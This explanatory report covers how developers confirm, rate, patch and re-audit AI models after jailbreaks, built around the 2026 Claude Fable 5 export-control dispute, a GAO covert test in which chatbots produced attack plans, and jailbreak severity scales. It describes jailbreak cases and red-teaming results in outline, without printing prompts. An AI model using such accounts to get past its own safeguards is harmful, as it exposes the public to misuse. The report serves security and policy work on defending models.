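# Patching and re-auditing deployed AI models after a vulnerability is found: when a full audit is warranted

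## What vulnerabilities, patches and audits are for an AI model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the model on text, then trains it further to be useful and to refuse certain requests, such as help with malware or biological weapons. Most developers of the most capable models also run classifiers (separate, smaller models that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful), limit who gets access, and monitor use for signs of abuse. All of these measures, including the training to refuse, are called safeguards. Before a major release, the developer, often with outside testers, examines what the model can do, how it behaves and how well the safeguards hold. The developer relies partly on this examination, called an audit, to decide whether to release the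 model.

Sooner or later somebody finds a way past a safeguard. The developer then has to fix the flaw and work out how much of the audit is still valid. Repeating the whole audit after every finding would be slow and expensive. Checking only the reported trick costs less, but it can miss a wider failure that made the trick possible.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A reproducible way to make a deployed model or its safeguards fail at something they are meant to do | One way of framing a request gets a chatbot to write working malware in eight tries out of ten |
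| Patch | Any change that removes or blocks a vulnerability, in the weights or in what surrounds them | The developer retrains a classifier to catch requests framed that way |
| Audited configuration | The exact combination of weights, safeguards, settings, tools and access rules that an audit examined | The May weights, the third version of the classifier, web browsing off, business customers only |
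| Targeted re-test | Testing of the reported vulnerability, its close variants and the most likely side effects, and nothing else | Testers replay the framing with fifty rewordings and check that ordinary programming questions still get answers |
| Partial re-audit | Renewed examination of every safety claim that depended on the part that failed or changed | Testers go back over everything the malware classifier is supposed to stop, in every product that uses it |
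| Full audit | Renewed examination of all safety claims: capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and the developer's processes | Testers start again, including on biology, deception and how the company handles incident reports |

The best-known kind of vulnerability is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak is universal if the same technique works on a wide range of forbidden requests, but most jailbreaks are much narrower.

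The audited configuration is easy to lose track of because an audit supports conclusions about one combination of parts, while customers and officials talk about a product name, and the parts behind that name can change from week to week. Strictly, any patch creates a configuration that nobody has audited. In practice, a change matters if it is material, meaning large enough that at least one conclusion of the last audit needs new evidence.

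### Why a model flaw is not a software bug

An engineer who fixes an ordinary software bug can usually find the faulty line, correct it, and show that the input that used to crash the program no longer does. A language model has no such line to correct, because its tendency to refuse comes from training on examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that this training only approximates the boundary between what the model should answer and what it should refuse. A developer can move the boundary and improve the approximation with better examples, but no model generalises perfectly from its examples to every possible request, so some requests will always fall on the wrong side.

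A fix for an AI model is less certain than a fix for ordinary software, because models usually choose their words partly at random and attackers vary their wording. A patch therefore works only with some probability. If it stops 99 attempts in 100, someone who could make a hundred independent attempts would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that is watching may close the account long before the hundredth.

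A new attack can also undermine an old audit even if the model has not changed. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak for a set of defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they had found narrower ones. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results do not show a trend because the systems were different, but better attack methods had appeared in between.

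Patches also differ in their side effects. A model uses the same weights for every answer, so retraining it to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to requests unrelated to the flaw. This is a regression if something that worked before the change fails after it. A patch outside the weights, such as a new classifier, doesn't change the model, but it can block harmless requests that used to get through (false positives), which to a user looks much like a worse model.

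### From report to release

The work after a finding has a natural order:

1. Someone reports the vulnerability, ideally with the exact prompts and answers.
2. The developer reproduces it on the configuration that is live, and tries near variants.
3. It rates the severity, which depends mainly on how much new harm the flaw makes possible, how widely the technique works and how easily other people could get hold of it.
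4. It contains the problem while it prepares a fix, by closing accounts, switching off a feature or, at the extreme, withdrawing the model.
5. It patches, in the weights or around them.
6. It tests the patch against the technique and its variants, and checks for regressions.
7. It updates the risk assessment. Where the assessment takes the form of a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough for a stated use), the developer looks for the steps that leaned on the part that failed.
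8. It chooses the scope of the re-audit, according to how many of those steps have lost their support.
9. It releases the patched configuration and records what changed.
10. It monitors for the old technique, for new ones and for complaints from users.

The order should be flexible, because a flaw that criminals are already using needs to be contained before anyone has finished rating it. CNAS proposes that the US government run a similar process, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, rate the result and match the response to the rating. It also proposes a useful check, running the same attack against other companies' models. That comparison was central to the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

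### Claude Fable 5 before the report

Anthropic released two products on 9 June 2026 that ran on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic therefore relied on safeguards (training to refuse, classifiers, access controls and after-the-fact monitoring) to keep ordinary users from the hacking abilities of Mythos.

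Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that the company's own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic never claimed that the safeguards would stop every jailbreak. It expected people to find narrower ones, and relied on jailbreaks being either narrow or hard to produce, and on catching the people who used them. CNAS, citing the model card Anthropic published with Fable 5, adds that UK AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Since jailbreaks were already known to exist, a report of one could damage the launch assessment only by showing that it was broad, easy to produce or dangerous in a way the assessment had ruled out.

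### The report and the order

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, telephoned administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. It also reports that at least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, three days after Fable's public release.

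Commerce relied on a 2018 export-control statute that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating a model as a controlled item is novel, as is treating remote access to it as an export. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada asked a court to set the order aside.

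The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time. The only sources for its side are letters that reporters saw, unnamed officials and David Sacks, a presidential adviser who was formerly the administration's lead on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that his reason was the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or take the model down, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives Sacks's account in detail.

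Anthropic's side gives a different account. A person briefed on Amodei's calls told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company was happy to discuss the concerns. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on the Friday, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours in talks earlier that day trying and failing to get the model withdrawn. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a company can be willing to discuss a flaw but unwilling to withdraw a product over it. Nobody has made public whether Anthropic had the full Amazon report when it declined.

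Containment came before the two sides had agreed on what the flaw was, which is not the usual order. It was also the bluntest kind available. CNAS lists a milder option, limiting access to users with a verified identity, but Anthropic could not have set that up in an afternoon.

### How bad was it?

Anthropic gave its fullest answer in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the controls ended. The Amazon technique got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, many of them found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers no capability that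 they couldn't already get from other models on the market.

The comparison is the strongest point in Anthropic's favour, but it relies on Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report, though she got it from Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's reaction was out of line with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

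Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It places the jailbreaks reported so far in its mildest category, which covers those that mostly reach no further than this margin. Yet in a later description of the classifiers' purpose, Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk work that Fable should block, and finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. The one exploit demonstration looks closer to the high-risk group. Given what Haiku could do, the output may well have been of little use to an attacker and therefore harmless, but that does not establish whether the safeguard did its job.

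The comparison also does not fully address the government's worry. Sacks argued that the technique defeated the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and that a way of operating a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. If the barrier is what matters, what the technique produced in Amazon's tests is less important than what else it could have produced. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover the vulnerabilities in the report, and it describes no attempt to try the technique on harder targets. Neither Amazon nor the government has published such an attempt. On 26 June, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

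The amount of re-testing needed depends on which position is right. If the finding was narrow and low in value, it fits what Anthropic had predicted at launch, and a targeted re-test is a reasonable response. If it showed that the barrier was weak in general, every claim that depended on the barrier needed fresh evidence, including nearly every claim about Fable's cyber risk.

### The patch and the return

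Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging.

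All of this rests on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts behind the 99%, how much they differed from Amazon's original wording, or how many more harmless requests the new classifier stops. A figure for "the specific technique" is also weak evidence about a different technique aimed at the same weakness.

Anthropic cites CAISI as outside confirmation, writing that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI appears to have published no statement of its own. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm analysis, repeats the verdict but gives no source for it besides Anthropic. The verdict is also odd evidence of a repair, because it applies to the old safeguards too. Either CAISI did not think the Amazon finding was serious, or the description is too loose to reflect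 the difference the patch made.

The government has said little about the repair. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited an evaluation by the department's export-control bureau of the diversion risks the models "now" presented, and said that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

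The classifier cannot have been the only reason the controls were lifted, because Anthropic describes it as a change to Fable, and the controls on Mythos were lifted too. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to the Reuters account in iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and that the detailed terms are not public. A developer in Anthropic's position cannot tell from the letter what repair would be sufficient next time.

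Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws, for new cyber jailbreaks of the model. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### What Anthropic and the government re-examined

The publicly documented new work covers one part of the system. Anthropic tested the new classifier against the reported technique and compared the technique's results with what weaker models could do, which amounts to a targeted re-test. Anthropic says CAISI also tested the safeguards before and after the change, but the scope of those tests is unknown. If they covered everything the cyber safeguards are meant to stop, they would come close to a partial re-audit.

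In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reports no new tests of the model's general capabilities, biology safeguards or alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends, for instance without deceiving anyone). Omitting these tests is reasonable if the model's weights did not change, because earlier findings about its knowledge and conduct should still hold. The only technical change Anthropic describes is a classifier, but it does not explicitly say that the weights stayed the same. No outsider has published an examination of Anthropic's procedures for receiving and acting on reports, although the dispute of 12 June was partly about those procedures.

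Fable has kept changing since. Later in the summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its separate biology classifier and retrained it to let more harmless research through, then checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful material. The label "claude-fable-5" had not changed since 9 June, but F5, a security company that scores models for resistance to attack, noted that its later result under that label belonged to the revised model.

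## Confirming a reported vulnerability and rating its severity

Before patching a flaw, a developer has to confirm that it exists in the product people are using now and work out how much it matters. The steps are to take in the report, reproduce the flaw on the current version, try variants and related models, compare the result with what weaker tools already allow, rate the severity, and set a deadline. Amazon could call government officials about its finding on Fable 5, but many people who find a jailbreak struggle to reach even the company that made the model.

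### Getting a report to the developer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. They write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

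Google says it relies on the reporting tools inside its products because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools and found that they could complain about a single answer but had nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. They also found no promise that anyone would act on a report. They dispute Google's reason too, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, it would benefit from knowing the details early.

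OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay for findings related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must first accept the researcher, who then signs a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic decides awards at its own discretion and grades answers against an internal rubric, according to its *Model safety bug bounty program*.

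Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is justified, because anyone can use a working jailbreak that gets out before the fix. They object that the secrecy terms last long after that danger has passed. It is also unclear whether a researcher who has signed them may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic has looser terms elsewhere. Its bounty policy for ordinary software flaws supports researchers' right to publish what they find. The programme for cyber jailbreaks that it opened after the Fable 5 dispute requires no non-disclosure agreement, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, and leaves them free to tell other affected companies. It also pays nothing, although Anthropic has argued that a lack of well-paid channels could push people to sell jailbreaks on the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between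 the cyber and weapons programmes to outside pressure. The timing fits that explanation, but the terms may also differ because nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon once they are public, while software makers can often fix a published software flaw.

They suggest fear of lawsuits as a third explanation for companies' silence, because a written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. The incentive is real, but they offer no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason.

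Their proposed agreement would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. These terms address the main argument for secrecy and would do the developer little harm, except perhaps to its reputation. Eventually, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's process, though it only helps if the developers respond.

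### Reproducing the flaw on the current version

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, ran a covert test that shows why the version matters. Its staff tried to get four chatbots to help plan attacks, randomly assigning two of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to a bombing and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the safeguards on all four triggered at some point, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO had experts check the results. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that, according to GAO's Kevin Walsh, the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

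GAO's report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October and came out on 18 November. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. By November the companies had moved beyond those versions. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to safety improvements in its GPT-6 models. SpaceXAI wrote to GAO that it had improved every layer of its technology since the test, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

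The findings were still true of the products GAO tested, but a reader in November could not tell from them whether the same requests still worked. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and gave no basis for comparing the four platforms.

OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and generally got more refusals and safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), which notes that GAO's report contains no independent check of this. Replaying old requests is a sensible first step, but it doesn't test what happens when a person is refused and tries something else. A clean replay therefore shows that the old wording has stopped working, but it is much weaker evidence that the same investigators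 would fail if given another 12 hours.

Anthropic asked GAO for more detail to reproduce the results. GAO's public report left out the prompts and did not name the chatbot behind each plan, which is understandable given the subject. Such details can still be shared privately. Walsh said GAO had discussed more than 300 prompts with one of the companies.

To be useful, a report needs the full exchange, the date and time, the product and its settings, any tools the model could use, and the number of attempts, including the failures. The date may be the most useful item because it lets the provider look up what it was serving. The product's name isn't enough, since "the GPT-5 series" covers several models and a provider can retrain a classifier without changing the name.

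Ideally, the provider runs the reported prompts several times on both the configuration the reporter used and the one now live. The first test checks whether the report was right, and the second checks whether users are still exposed. If the technique works only on the old configuration, the provider still has to find out why, because a deliberate fix will probably last, but a side effect of some other update could disappear with the next one.

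### Trying variants and other models

A reported prompt is only one example of a weakness, so testers vary the wording, the subject and the length of the exchange to see how far the weakness extends. They also test older versions still on sale, versions of the same model with different safeguards, and any product that shares the classifier that failed.

A developer can try the reported attack on other companies' models to learn whether the problem is specific to its own. In July 2026, FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques to run 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249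 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the other two without finding one.

The zero results depend on the test's method. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. The test is better evidence of what cheap, public techniques can do, and the gap between the models on that measure is very large.

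### Comparing the result with what weaker tools allow

A jailbreak matters mostly for what it adds to an attacker's existing options. To measure this, testers give the same task to the jailbroken model, to weaker models that anyone can use, and to people with a search engine and ordinary tools. They then compare success, time and the skill required. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the comparison with weaker models, while GAO made neither comparison in its investigation. When Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over a web search, GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. Without that comparison, the GAO results show that safeguards failed but not how much the failures would have helped a terrorist.

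Choosing the comparison is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, which later published one of the three rating schemes below, still regarded the question as open in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). One difficulty is whether to count rival models with weak safeguards. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that costs $58 to break, a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds little, and it makes sense to rate it as less urgent. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company lowers everyone's ratings, and each can point to the others as a reason to wait.

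### Three ways to rate a jailbreak

In or just before the second half of 2026, CNAS, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum each proposed a way to rate jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The three proposals overlap heavily.

| What it measures | CNAS, June | Anthropic's draft, July | Frontier Model Forum 1.0, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it makes possible | Unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain |
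| Range of tasks it works on | Universality | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Partly under diffusion | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Ease of getting hold of it | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Length of task it works for | Depth | No separate axis | No separate component |
| Result | A judgement, with no formula | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

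CNAS wrote its axes for government officials and let them decide how to weigh each one. The depth axis measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task in which the model acts on its own. That difference matters more as models do more work unsupervised. CNAS also separates public techniques from public prompts, because anyone can paste in a prompt without understanding it.

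Anthropic calls its scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). A rater first scores capability gain, one of four axes. The top score of 4 is for output that is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Output that is often wrong scores lower because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out what works. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater adds the scores on all four axes to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

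A rater can raise the formula's provisional level if it seems too low for the danger, but can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a weakness that combines with other open findings to make them all worse.

The Forum scores each of its four components from 0 to 3, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes both ends of each scale. A capability gain of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, and a 3 means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. A scope of 0 means the technique is tied to one action or target, and a 3 means it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign. Ease of deployment runs from work that an expert must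 constantly steer to automated work that a beginner can start. Ease of discovery runs from techniques that require heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure to ones that anybody can look up.

Capability gain matters most in the Forum's scheme and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The Forum warns that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but leaves it to ordinary policies and security ratings. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 before then. Kumari says in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the scheme on different jailbreaks, so the definitions may well change.

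### Scoring one finding

In an invented case, a university team spends four months, and a great deal of money on model usage, looking for a way past a public model's cyber safeguards. It finds one that works on every kind of hacking task the team tries, from finding software flaws to writing malware. The jailbroken model performs at an expert level, as well as it would without safeguards, and no other available tool is nearly as capable. A beginner who has the technique can use it on the first attempt and let the model do the rest. The team tells only the developer.

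| | When the team reports it | If the technique leaks | Once public tools can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Anthropic 4, Forum 3 | Anthropic 4, Forum 3 | 0 on both |
| Breadth or scope | Top score on both | Top score on both | Anthropic stops scoring; Forum 3 |
| Ease of use | Top score on both | Top score on both | Anthropic stops scoring; Forum 3 |
| Ease of getting hold of it | 0 on both | Top score on both | Anthropic stops scoring; Forum 3 |
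| Outcome | Top on three measures, 0 on the fourth | Critical on both | CJS-0; bottom of the Forum's scale |

The leak changes the total even though the model is the same. A developer that waits because the technique is hard to find is assuming it will stay that way, and may discover otherwise only when strangers start using it. Anthropic's rule that a rater may raise a level is useful here.

The rating in the last column falls sharply for another reason, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the model found it today through the same safeguard failure, the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

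A rating should therefore include a date and a list of the tools it assumes attackers have. The developer also needs to reassess the rating after a new release, because an old technique that works on a more capable successor can produce a larger capability gain, even if it scored zero a year earlier.

### Who grades, and what the scales miss

Developers usually grade findings about their own models, often against rubrics that outsiders can't see. They have a reason to rate severity low because they like to advertise how well their safeguards survived testing. Many developers already work with Gleave as a tester, but in Gleave's experience even they listen, then contest severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Anthropic bans lowering a severity level after the four axes are scored, but a developer that wants a low level can still score the axes low. Publishing the rubric,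 as Anthropic did, at least lets an outside expert redo the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add an appeal to an independent expert and publish statistics on how often companies overrule that expert.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about schemes that the rated companies own, and favors ownership by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author helped found OWASP's AI scoring project, so he isn't neutral either. Still, a government seems unlikely to accept a low rating from the company whose product is at stake, as the Fable 5 dispute showed.

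Both scoring schemes cover only cyber misuse, so neither would rate the GAO findings, which concerned explosives and physical attacks on substations. The CNAS axes could rate them, as could an older score from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, gives up to ten points based on the share of vendors and models affected, the range of subjects and the quality of the output. In its worked example, a technique scores 6.95 if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and gives answers of 80% quality. But the formula doesn't account for what an attacker could already do, so it can give a high score to a jailbreak that adds no new ability.

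The score also leaves out how the model is deployed. As Resilient Cyber points out, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot would get much the same score as the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems. Software security had a similar problem with CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, has replaced it as the basis for federal repair deadlines with a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and what it exposes. For AI, the organisation that built the model into its product has to do part of the rating, because the developer often won't know what the model can reach there.

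### Setting a deadline

*'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (Satter, 2026) reports that in June 2026 CISA, citing AI threats, cut the time US officials have to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days. That deadline would be hard for an AI developer to match, because the developer usually has to build and test its own patch, while those officials can often install one that somebody else has written. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks, though negotiations with the government took up some of that time.

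It makes sense to set two deadlines, a short one for containment and a longer one for a tested repair. For a critical finding, containment might mean switching off a feature the same day. The repair date can allow time for testing, and the developer should share that date with the person who reported the flaw. Under the older norms of software security, researchers typically kept quiet for a few months while the company worked, and were then free to publish. The prospect of publication gave the company a reason to finish the repair, and an open-ended promise of silence removes it.

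A severity rating is a good guide to these dates but not to how much of the last audit still holds. Suppose a technique switches off every cyber safeguard on a small model that offers nothing beyond what public tools can do. The technique is rated CJS-0, and because scoring stops at zero, the rater never records how broad it was. But it disproves any audit conclusion that no universal jailbreak existed, and the same safeguards may be protecting a much stronger model. Conversely, a narrow, unreliable technique that finds one very serious software flaw can justify a high level and an emergency response without contradicting an audit that predicted narrow jailbreaks. Alongside the overall level, the developer should record a score for every axis, including those the formula lets it skip, as well as which safeguard failed and which statement in the audit the finding contradicts.

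## Choosing a patch and knowing what it changes

After confirming and rating a vulnerability, a developer can choose from patches that range from closing one account to taking the model offline. These patches differ in how quickly they work and how long they remain effective. They also change different parts of the audited configuration, which largely determines how much testing is needed afterward. Blocking a user doesn't change the model the auditors examined, while retraining its weights could change any answer it gives.

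The options below start with the patch that changes the audited model least. The times are rough estimates for a developer who has already reproduced the flaw.

| Patch | How it works | Speed | What it alters | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking accounts or narrowing access | Shuts out certain users, or limits a risky feature to people the provider has checked | Minutes for an account, weeks for a new identity check | Access rules | Attackers open new accounts or pass the technique on |
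| Changing the system prompt or settings | Adds standing instructions, switches off a tool or makes a classifier stricter | Hours | Settings and tools | New variants get through, or harmless requests don't |
| Retraining a classifier | Trains a separate model on examples of the attack | Days to weeks | One safeguard | Attackers find a variant unlike the examples |
| Training the model further | Adjusts the weights so that the model responds differently | Days to weeks | The weights, and potentially every answer | The behaviour goes into hiding, or another one gets worse |
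| Removing knowledge | Adjusts the weights so that the model can't supply certain information | Weeks, if it works at all | The weights, including what the model can do | A little retraining brings the knowledge back |
| Returning to an earlier version | Puts the previous weights and safeguards back into service | Hours, if the provider kept them ready to run | Everything that changed since that version | Old flaws come back too |
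| Withdrawing the model | Stops serving it | Hours | Access, for everyone | Harmless users lose it, and copies elsewhere still run |

CNAS puts its responses in a different order, moving up from patching the jailbreak to a wider correction of the safeguards, then identity checks, and finally cutting off public access. That order makes sense for a government worried about disruption to users. For someone deciding what to re-test, identity checks belong near the bottom because they don't change the model.

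### Blocking accounts and narrowing access

Closing the accounts that used a technique takes minutes and doesn't affect the audit's findings about the model. But the flaw remains, and anyone else who learns the technique can use it from a new account, so bans work best while few people know it.

A longer-lasting measure is to limit access to people whose identity the provider has checked. The Frontier Model Forum, in a report on safeguards for advanced models, recommends making it hard for one person to create many accounts and watching for odd patterns, such as log-ins from unexpected places. It accepts that customers who handle classified or sensitive material may need less close monitoring. Providers also need to have the checks in place before an emergency, as Anthropic found in June when it couldn't verify its users' nationality.

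Access rules can separate legitimate users from criminals in cases where a classifier does so badly. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, ask a model for much the same help as criminals do, and differ only in their identity and authorisation. Anthropic blocks this kind of work on Fable 5, and expects to do so until it has better ways to limit it to trusted users. A provider with good identity checks could therefore respond to a jailbreak by restricting the dangerous tasks to verified users, without applying a stricter classifier to everyone else.

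### Changing instructions and settings

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation. The provider can add a warning about a certain kind of request and deploy it the same day, because the model doesn't need retraining. But the warning is only text, and an attacker can write a prompt that overrides it. The warning is also present in every conversation, so a poorly worded one can change answers to unrelated questions even though the weights are the same.

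*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared a patch of this sort with four others. A language model wrote text to add to each user's message, and revised it until the known attack failed and similar harmless messages still worked. With only the original attack examples to learn from, this patch did better than a retrained classifier. When the researchers generated hundreds of similar attacks for the defences to learn from, the patch hardly improved and the classifier overtook it. A prompt patch is therefore reasonable to ship on the first day, but a poor defence to still rely on a month later.

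Settings around the model can be just as quick to change. Anthropic can adjust the safety margin of its classifiers, and it set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining to reduce those blocks by about 85%. Anthropic argues that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The same approach suits a patch, since a developer can block too much right away and spend the following weeks working out what to allow again.

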